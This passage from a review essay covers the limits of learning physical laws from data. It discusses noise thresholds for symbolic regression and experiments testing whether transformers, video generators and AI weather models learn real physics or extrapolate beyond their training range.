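Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* Suppose a planet's energy E keeps a constant value E₀ along its orbit. Adding (E − E₀) times any smooth function to the equation of motion leaves the orbit unchanged, because the added term is zero all along it. A single orbit therefore cannot determine the equation unless the scientist already knows something about its form. Chaotic systems are easier to identify, because their paths pass through so many different states that fewer equations can match them. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that one path of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model, is enough to determine its equations among all analytic functions, which are very smooth. They suggest that many failures that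 researchers blame on their methods may come from the problem itself.

Their subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is too strong for searches with a limited list of candidate terms. Gallo and colleagues tested two equation-finding programs on a simplified model of the atmosphere. Changing one constant made the model settle at a point, cycle or behave chaotically. They scored the programs from 0 to 1 on whether they found the right terms and coefficients. When the model settled at a point, neither program scored above 0.25, even with 10,000 observations. When it followed a large cycle or was chaotic, both scored at least 0.99 with about 2,100 observations, and scores were not consistently higher for chaos than for the large cycle.

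In another test, Gallo and colleagues removed every correct term from the list of candidates. For a small cycle, one program still found equations that predicted held-out data perfectly in two of five trials. An equation can therefore have the form of a law and a perfect score without containing any correct terms. Judging a model by held-out data is difficult for equations as well as for neural networks.

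### How much noise hides a formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2023), Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues asked how much measurement noise makes a known formula unrecoverable. They calculated the values of two formulas, each with two input variables, at 25 to 400 random points with inputs between −2 and 2, and added random errors. A program then sampled formulas according to their probability given the data.

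The program compares formulas by description length, the length of the shortest message that encodes a formula and then encodes the data using that formula. A more complicated formula takes longer to encode but may shorten the encoding of the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues counted the true formula as learnable if no other formula gave a shorter description length.

For one of the formulas, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. With errors whose standard deviation was below about 0.6, the true formula always had the shortest description. Above 0.6, rivals began to win on some datasets, and above 2 they won on nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the sampled formulas were trivial, such as a constant. They estimate the threshold as the noise level at which a constant describes the data as briefly as the true formula does, which is approximately

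√[VN / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)]

Here V is the variance of the true formula's values over the range, N is the number of observations and k is the number of adjustable constants. Δ measures how much longer the true formula takes to state than a constant. With V = 1, k = 3 and Δ = 10, the threshold is about 1.9 for 100 observations and 3.5 for 400. This is an upper estimate, because another rival may be selected before the constant is.

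When the noise exceeds the threshold, no method can reliably identify the true formula from these data alone. The program's approach is optimal on average if its assumed frequencies of true formulas are correct. But a physicist may have additional information, such as a theory that excludes the rival formulas. More data also help, because with enough data the threshold rises above any fixed level of noise.

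Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues compared the program's best formula with neural networks with four hidden layers of ten ReLU units each. With high noise, both predicted about as well as possible, since almost all the error came from noise in the test data. With low noise, the formula's error fell along with the noise, but the networks' error stopped falling because they could not interpolate perfectly between the training points. Near the threshold, even the formula's predictions were worse than the best possible.

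At low noise, the failure is therefore due to the networks, or at least to small ones like these, but at high noise no method can identify the law from the data. The test did not measure extrapolation, because the test points came from the same range as the training points, although the team's plain-language article, *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, describes the predictions as extrapolations.

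A method can still recover part of a law when noise is above the threshold. Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, simulated two quantities, x and y, in which x influences y but not the reverse. With 2,000 observations and noise above the threshold, their method could not recover the formula, but it correctly found the direction of influence. At the lowest noise level, it also missed the exact formula, but this time because x had stayed within a narrow range. With ten times as much noise, x covered a wider range and the method recovered the formula exactly. The noise widened the range because it disturbed the system itself, which measurement errors would not have done.

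### Many formulas that fit equally well

Near the threshold, many quite different formulas describe the data about equally well. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, write that with real data this seems to be "the norm rather than the exception". Suppose a biologist measures a response y at twenty doses x between 0 and 1, with a random error of 0.1 in each measurement. Here are four formulas that might fit:

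| Formula | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e⁻ˣ | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1.7x/(1.7 + x) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| 0.92 ln(1 + x) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| x − 0.37x² | 0.41 | 0.63 | −0.33 | −27 |

At doses between 0 and 1, no two of the four formulas differ by more than 0.035. By the limit that Aguilar and colleagues calculated for two candidates, the biologist has at most a 55% chance of choosing correctly between the first two formulas, and at most a 71% chance between the last two, which differ most. At higher doses, the first formula levels off near 1, the second levels off near 1.7, the third keeps growing and the fourth becomes negative. The biologist may reject the fourth because a negative response is impossible, but that knowledge doesn't come from the data.

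Astronomers face the same problem with real data. In galaxies, the observed acceleration is closely related to the acceleration that the visible stars and gas should produce. Some see this relation as evidence for Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), a proposed change to the laws of motion. In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (2023), Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira searched exhaustively through short formulas for the relation. According to a later review, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), many of these formulas describe the data better than the standard MOND ones.

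This is weak evidence against MOND, because Desmond and colleagues also generated artificial data from MOND itself and found that the search would not be expected to recover the formula behind them. They concluded that the galaxy data cover too narrow a range, with too much uncertainty, to establish or rule out a law of this kind. A scientist can run the same check on any discovered formula by generating data from a known law, with realistic noise and range, and seeing whether the method recovers that law.

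*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when noise makes many models about equally accurate, some simple ones are likely to be among them. Noise can therefore make it easier to find a short, accurate formula but harder to know whether it is the right one.

### Whether there is a short law to find

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues knew that a short formula existed because they had generated the data from it. In much of biology, nobody knows whether such a formula exists. *Stability selection enables robust learning of differential equations from limited noisy data* notes that mathematical models have been less successful in biology, neuroscience and ecology than in physics and engineering, and attributes this to a lack of known first principles.

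The number of variables is part of the difficulty. *Probabilistic Models, Compressible Interactions, and Neural Coding* points out that an image of just 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, far too many to measure the probability of each. A record of 100 nerve cells, each active or silent, has just as many. Physical theories usually restrict the possibilities severely, but for living systems researchers have to learn the restrictions from data. If a cell's behaviour depends on thousands of separate interactions, its shortest accurate description may be almost as long as a list of those interactions. A fitted network would then be a reasonable model of the cell, and its failure to yield a short law would not be a defect.

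A short law can exist even when a search for a short formula fails. Newton's law of gravitation describes how three bodies attract one another, but no general formula made of familiar functions gives their positions at every later time. A search for the equation of motion might therefore succeed even though a search for a formula for the positions would fail.

There may also be a short law at a coarser scale, even if the details have none. Gregor Mendel found that crossing two hybrid pea plants gives about one white-flowered plant in four, long before anyone knew the chemistry of genes. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo cite a 2025 study of human mobility that found short formulas, similar in form to the law of gravitation, for how many people travel between places. They say many formulas are about equally plausible in this case, so a formula can be useful without being the only one that fits. Such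 a formula can predict the traffic between two towns, but a coarse law can't predict finer details, such as where a particular resident will go.

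## Experiments on systems whose law is known

Researchers can't check whether a network has learned the law that a cell follows if they don't know that law. Several groups have therefore trained networks on systems with textbook equations, such as planets, pendulums and colliding balls, and tested whether the networks behave as the equations require. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that good results where people know the underlying reality give them more confidence in predictions where they don't.

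### Ten million simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and three colleagues tested whether a neural network could get from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's laws. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The orbits were shaped like those of known exoplanets, and the simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, either a week or six months apart.

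The network was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million weights. Transformers usually work with tokens, numbered units that stand for pieces of text. Vafa and colleagues therefore divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each one-seventieth of the Earth–Sun distance wide, and gave each bin its own token. They trained the network on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

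It did this very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.) Compared with assuming that the planet had not moved, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead. But the new systems came from the same simulation as the old ones, so these scores measure interpolation.

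### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its present state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned to organise orbits by state. Accurate predictions could not settle this, because many methods lead to the same predictions. So they fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on new tasks with few examples, and studied how it generalised from them. They call this procedure an inductive bias probe, because what a network does with so little data depends mostly on its inductive bias.

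In one of their simpler experiments, a walker moves along a row of five positions, and the network receives only the list of moves. Starting from the left end, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second position. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and have it label other lists. If the network keeps track of the position, it will give those two lists the same label, whatever the labels are. The researchers repeat this many times with different random labels and compute two scores, one for treating equal positions alike and one for keeping different positions apart. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no information. The transformer's preferred next move was legal every time, but its scores were only 0.48 and 0.68. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

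For planets, the state is a list of continuous quantities, so the procedure is slightly different:

1. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 points taken from orbits. They paired every point with a number calculated from its Newtonian state, using a different random linear formula for each dataset.
2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
3. All 100 copies predicted the numbers for the same set of new points.
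4. For each pair of new points x and x′, the researchers calculated how similar the predictions were:

I(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²

Here m(x) is one copy's prediction for x, and the average runs over the 100 copies.

5. They did the same with a comparison model that received the true state instead of the orbit.

The network did not generalise by state. If it had, it would have given similar predictions for the same pairs of points as the comparison model did. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

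### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned the force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. A very simple comparison model did well. It received the true states and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law the predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression separately on five random samples of 1,000 points each, using the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

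| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses, and three do not contain the distance. When the researchers applied the same search to the comparison model's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times.

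They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is probably too strong, because all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network. More likely, no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits the predicted forces, and the search returned a different poor fit each time, as it can when the data are too noisy to reveal a formula.

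The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the network. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its positions contain hardly any information about that mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star. The comparison model received the mass directly, while the network had to infer it from two labelled points that the researchers supplied for each test orbit.

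The missing masses cannot be the whole explanation, because two of their other tests avoid this problem. In the solar-system test, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their masses can be inferred from their motion. The search then returned m₁e⁻ʳ, which does weaken with distance but is still wrong.

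### Othello and the legal moves

Results from the board game Othello suggest what a network may learn instead of the full state. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move can flip some of the opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, each recorded only as a list of moves. The networks' preferred next move was legal more than 99% of the time.

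The researchers then fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board. When it drew the wrong board, that board often allowed the same next moves as the true one. On the inductive bias probe, all five types of network were also worse at distinguishing two different boards when both allowed the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs. This makes sense given the training task, since a network can predict a legal move without representing the exact colour of every disc. Similarly, a network can predict a planet's next position without calculating the force on it.

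After fine-tuning, the transformer pretrained on game moves identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that pretraining. So the network had stored a good deal about the board, though not in a form that it applied consistently to new tasks.

The same study also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the values at the other positions, and most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three of those tested.

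### How tokens damaged the map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in February 2026 with *From Kepler to Newton*, which attributes much of the failure to the tokens. The network initially represents each of the 7,000 bins by a random list of numbers, so bin 3,500 is no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, and it cannot calculate an inverse-square force without a good measure of distance.

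To find out how well it had learned this, they applied a linear probe to the network that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe is a linear fit that tests whether a quantity can be read from a network's internal activations. The best fit recovered the coordinates of the bins with an R² of about 0.86. On a map 100 Earth–Sun distances wide, that amounts to a typical error of about 11 Earth–Sun distances, or twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds in the recovered coordinates.

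The network's own predictions were far more accurate than this. It must therefore have had better information about position, in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Liu and colleagues accept that a network could store the map nonlinearly, but they show that a good linear map is possible with other settings. In small experiments with sine waves, the error in the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

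where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, twice as many bins need about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, however, the improvement slowed in the largest datasets, of up to 100 million tokens. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped much more, though bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's group had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as input for the next step, which made simulated planets fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave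 more accurate orbits than tokens at every dataset size.

### Why the better predictor was Kepler's

Even with these changes, the network did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. In Newtonian mechanics two positions are enough, if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

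The first two terms describe motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term, which gravity determines, bends the planet's path towards the sun. A longer context also makes it possible to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

They trained networks with different contexts and used linear probes to look for the quantities that each method needs:

| Context | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse's size, shape and direction |
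|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a context of two positions, the network calculated something very close to Newton's force, and with 100 it calculated the properties of Kepler's ellipse. The transition between them was gradual.

The longer context also gave more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A researcher who chose between these networks by prediction error would therefore choose the Keplerian one. This counts against the hope that networks will learn the underlying law if they predict well enough.

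The equation above makes the result for two positions less surprising. A network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two has to supply the acceleration term somehow, so a probe is likely to find it. All the simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe or Vafa's force test on their networks, so they showed that the force is present inside the network, but not that the network would apply it to a new task. They also had to find the force themselves, because the network doesn't output an equation.

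Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, later tried to improve the forecasts by adding physics to the training. They used nearly the same design as Vafa's study, including the 7,000 bins, and trained transformers of about 109 million weights on 100,000 pairs of orbiting bodies. Some of the networks also had to estimate angular momentum during training. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is why Kepler's rule of equal areas holds. The extra task made the forecasts more accurate, even though the estimate played no part in them. But better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long forecasts, a mismatch between accuracy on the physics and accuracy on the orbit that also appeared with the two contexts.

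### Balls that change speed

Neither Vafa's group nor Liu's tested orbits outside the training range. Video researchers have directly tested models outside their training range, and the early results were bad. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million clips of simple simulated scenes in two dimensions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. Each generator received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed of every ball, and had to produce the rest.

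For the ball at constant speed, a generator with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million clips, had an average velocity error of 0.012 inside the training range. Measuring speed from the video accounted for 0.010 of this. With speeds or sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger networks did not reliably reduce this error. For a medium-sized network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

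The law in this case is very simple, since the ball keeps a constant speed. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a generator on slow balls (speeds 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4) and tested it on speeds in between. The generated balls sped up or slowed down towards a speed from the training data. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the two ranges, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

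The researchers call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the generator imitates the most similar training example instead of following a general rule. The clearest evidence comes from a generator trained only on fast balls. When they added mirror-image clips to the training data, in which the balls moved the other way, slow balls sometimes reversed direction mid-video. They also trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 cases, the object changed into the shape that had its colour in training.

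The video generators did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight types of object and tested the generators on combinations absent from training. Human judges found 67% of the videos physically abnormal when the training data had 6 combinations, and 10% when it had 60 combinations and ten times as many clips. More varied data can therefore turn some apparently new situations into interpolation, but it does not help with speeds beyond any in the data.

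### Lamps in an earthquake

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that researchers can tell from a video generator's internal activations whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the generator's own videos break the same physical laws. These errors may therefore come partly from how a generator uses what it has learned.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested this with six large video generators that other developers had trained on general video. They trained the generators further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, rewarding only accurate video and including no physical equations. Before this further training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

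A real pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians, the period is

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

so a swing of 60° takes 7.1% longer than a swing of 10°. This effect was almost absent from the training data, because most of the swings were small. It accounted for only 0.74% of the motion, measured by squared displacement. But after two seconds of a true swing as input, five of the six generators reproduced it. Li and colleagues checked that the generators were not copying the period from those two seconds. They replaced the input with an artificial swing that lacked the effect, and the generators' own swings still showed most of it.

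When the generators received only a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, most of them failed. In some videos the lamp stayed where it was. A single picture does not show how fast the lamp is moving, and predicting its motion from a law requires both its initial position and its initial speed. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a generator can produce a wrong video because it started from the wrong position or speed, rather than because it has not learned the law.

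The training data contained a few wide swings, so this was not pure extrapolation. Pendulum length gives a stricter test. The training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Three of the generators always produced swings whose timing matched a length outside the training range, shorter for the short lamp and longer for the long one. A fourth did so in at least 33 of 36 cases. If the generators had copied the nearest training example, the timing would have matched a length inside the range.

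Li and colleagues also trained two networks on the same clips without pretraining them on general video. On lamps like those in the training data, these networks had about half the error of the best pretrained generator. But they extrapolated the length in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, and when a scene contained three lamps, they merged them into one. Again, the networks that were most accurate inside the training range had not learned the most general behaviour.

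The pretrained generators may have benefited from seeing swinging objects in their original training videos. If so, their real training range is much wider than 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and its exact limits are unknown. Kang and colleagues had trained from scratch to avoid this uncertainty. The generators also still had difficulty with sudden events. In a related test with a block rocking on the floor, the generator reproduced only 31% of the drop in speed at each impact.

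An AI system can perform a task well with a poor model of the physics, just as it can forecast well with one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, and use a network to predict what each action will do. Some controlled the machine well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one system that worked from images, the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with its predictions alone. Its performance on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply, so the removed parts had been compensating for the bad predictions.

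### Chaos from calm data

The most striking success outside a training range comes from a very small transformer, with 8,304 weights. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes its training on the logistic map, a simple model of a population that changes from year to year:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the size of the population, from 0 to 1, and r controls how fast it grows. The training data covered r from 2 to 3, where the population always settles at a steady value. As r rises above 3, the population alternates between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. Each of these doubling stages covers a smaller range of r than the last, by a ratio that approaches 4.6692.

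The transformer reproduced the whole pattern, including cycles of up to 128 values, with a ratio of 4.6687. A network can therefore predict kinds of behaviour that never occurred in its training data, and transformers do not always fail outside their training range.

This equation is unusually easy to extrapolate, however. For any given x, the next value is proportional to r, and the training data included starting values of x across the range from 0 to 1. To get from r = 3 to r = 4, the network only had to extend straight lines, which Xu and colleagues had found networks do well. The chaos comes from repeating the calculation many times. Other systems can be harder. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* cites experiments from 2026 in which transformers failed to predict a collapse that was absent from their training data.

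### Looking for a law that nobody knows

The researchers in all these experiments knew the answer in advance. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the Newtonian state before they could test for it, and Liu and colleagues had to choose the quantities for their linear probes. Both groups acknowledge this limitation, which means that a negative result rules out only the description they tested. If Liu and colleagues had looked only for forces, they would have judged the long-context network a mediocre Newtonian model and missed that it was an excellent Keplerian one. If a network contained a correct description that no physicist had thought of, these methods would not find it.

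Tests of behaviour are easier to apply to systems whose law is unknown. A researcher can check whether a network extrapolates to a longer pendulum by timing one with a stopwatch, without knowing the equation. Such a test can show that a model's predictions hold in new conditions without showing what law it follows.

Known systems are still useful for finding weaknesses in a design. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose very simple machines because a design that cannot learn accurate dynamics there is unlikely to learn them in a more complex system, though success on simple machines does not guarantee success on harder systems. But a failure may come from a detail of the design, as with the 7,000 bins, rather than from neural networks in general.

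The successes also depended on prior knowledge. Lemos and colleagues had recovered the law of gravitation from planetary data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues assumed much less, but they tried a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. If the law had been unknown, they could not have chosen two positions from the prediction errors, which were lower with 100 positions.

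## Tests of weather and climate models on conditions they never saw

Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but forecasters must work from imperfect measurements of the globe. Weather and climate are therefore a more realistic test of fitted networks than simulated planets or bouncing balls.

### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a cell, so scientists represent them with approximate formulas that they partly tune to data. A learned model replaces all of this with a network M, which takes the state of the atmosphere x and returns the state some hours later, typically six:

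x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The computer feeds each output back in as the next input until the forecast covers several days.

Most of these networks train on ERA5, a global record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so that model's equations have shaped the training data. Most networks also start their forecasts from conditions estimated by a physics-based system. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, the data and starting conditions for learned models will deteriorate too.

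The best learned models now forecast ordinary weather better than the leading physics-based system, and much faster. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of air temperature over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 25% lower error than the European Centre's physics-based system. A routine statistical correction cut the physics-based system's error by 14%, which left WeatherNext 2's error about 13% lower. For tropical cyclones from 2023 to 2025, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a specialised network, WeatherNext Cyclones, forecast a storm's path, strength and size as accurately, on average, as leading operational models did a day or more later.

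### Cyclones stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a network trained without strong tropical cyclones. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train. Cyclones are rated from Category 1 to 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. The team removed every training example in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This eliminated roughly Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.

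For comparison, they made another training set of the same size by randomly removing examples that had no strong cyclones. They also made two sets with strong cyclones removed from a single region, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
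|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |

The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that a weak storm would strengthen for about a day, until its pressure approached 988 hPa, and then almost stop strengthening. If the forecast started with a storm already stronger than this, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other networks, so this failure did not show up in ordinary test scores.

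The training data for these networks still included low pressure, in deep storms from outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it mainly from condensing water vapour. The two also differ in how wind relates to pressure. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped more. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as those trained on all the data.

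This is the clearest evidence that a learned weather model cannot extrapolate to stronger storms, because the researchers changed only the training data. However, they tested a single older model on one kind of extreme weather. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in the same way, but training those repeatedly would take far more computing power.

### Record heat, cold and wind

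An easier test uses weather that broke records after a network's training period. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used data from 1979 to 2017 to identify the records for each calendar month at each point of a grid over land. The weather in 2020 broke these records for heat in 162,751 cases, for cold in 32,991 and for wind in 53,345. A single heatwave can account for many cases, since neighbouring points often break their records together.

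Zhang and colleagues compared three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's detailed physics-based forecast. The networks mostly had smaller errors over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in their training data.

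Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair. Developers often train such networks to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 °C and 40 °C are equally likely, the best prediction by this measure is 37 °C. HRES instead calculates a single possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 40 °C.

Averaging can also produce errors that grow without limit as the margin grows. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution and the best possible forecast accounts for 90% of their variation. This forecast will be 1 degree too low on average for days that turn out 10 degrees hotter than the mean, and 1.5 degrees too low for days 15 degrees hotter.

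But averaging probably doesn't explain the whole difference. HRES had its largest advantage in short forecasts, when the possible outcomes are still close together. HRES also did better than one version of GraphCast when Zhang and colleagues compared them on cases in which both had predicted a record, which avoids selecting cases by what actually happened.

Wessel and colleagues then compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities had 24% less error than those of the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

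The ranking also depends on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational estimates of the weather. When they used ERA5 instead, WeatherNext 2 lost most of its advantage and was sometimes worse than the physics-based ensemble. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2's error for record-breaking conditions was 10% lower than the ensemble's at three days and 19% lower at three and a half days.

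They acknowledge that networks may still extrapolate badly. Their results show only that the best networks are currently no worse than the leading physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. They did not test cold or wind, and they covered a single year.

### Rain in Dubai and examples from elsewhere

A temperature that is unprecedented in London is common in Seville, and the networks trained on data from both. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call learning from stronger events in other places "translocation" and learning from weaker events in the same place "extrapolation".

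The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. The neural networks GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Storms of the same type had produced at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

To find out whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. GraphCast then predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for the Dubai storm, though it still predicted the winds and pressure well.

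This shows that examples from elsewhere affect the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated without them, because the altered data contained false examples in which even very moist storms produced no more than 30 mm of rain. Training on these would have made the network predict too little rain even if it had previously learned the correct relationship. The FourCastNet experiment is easier to interpret because the researchers removed strong storms instead of falsifying them.

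Neural networks can predict rare weather poorly even when their training data contain examples of it. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this error to the networks' tendency to smooth out small details. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found a similar problem in Pangu-Weather, which beat physics-based models on typhoon paths overall but poorly predicted the rare paths with sudden turns.

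### Realistic responses to artificial disturbances

The best early evidence that these networks learn some physics is in Hakim and Masanam's *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023). They gave Pangu-Weather average atmospheric conditions with isolated disturbances added, an input unlike any real weather in its training data. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A small disturbance in the North Pacific jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. In a third test, a small disturbance developed into a hurricane, and in a fourth, winds and pressure adjusted to each other as they do on a rotating planet.

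A network could not have done this by finding the most similar day in its training data and repeating what happened next. However, the disturbances were unusual in their arrangement, not their strength. Similarly, the video generators described earlier coped better with new combinations of familiar objects than with speeds outside their training range.

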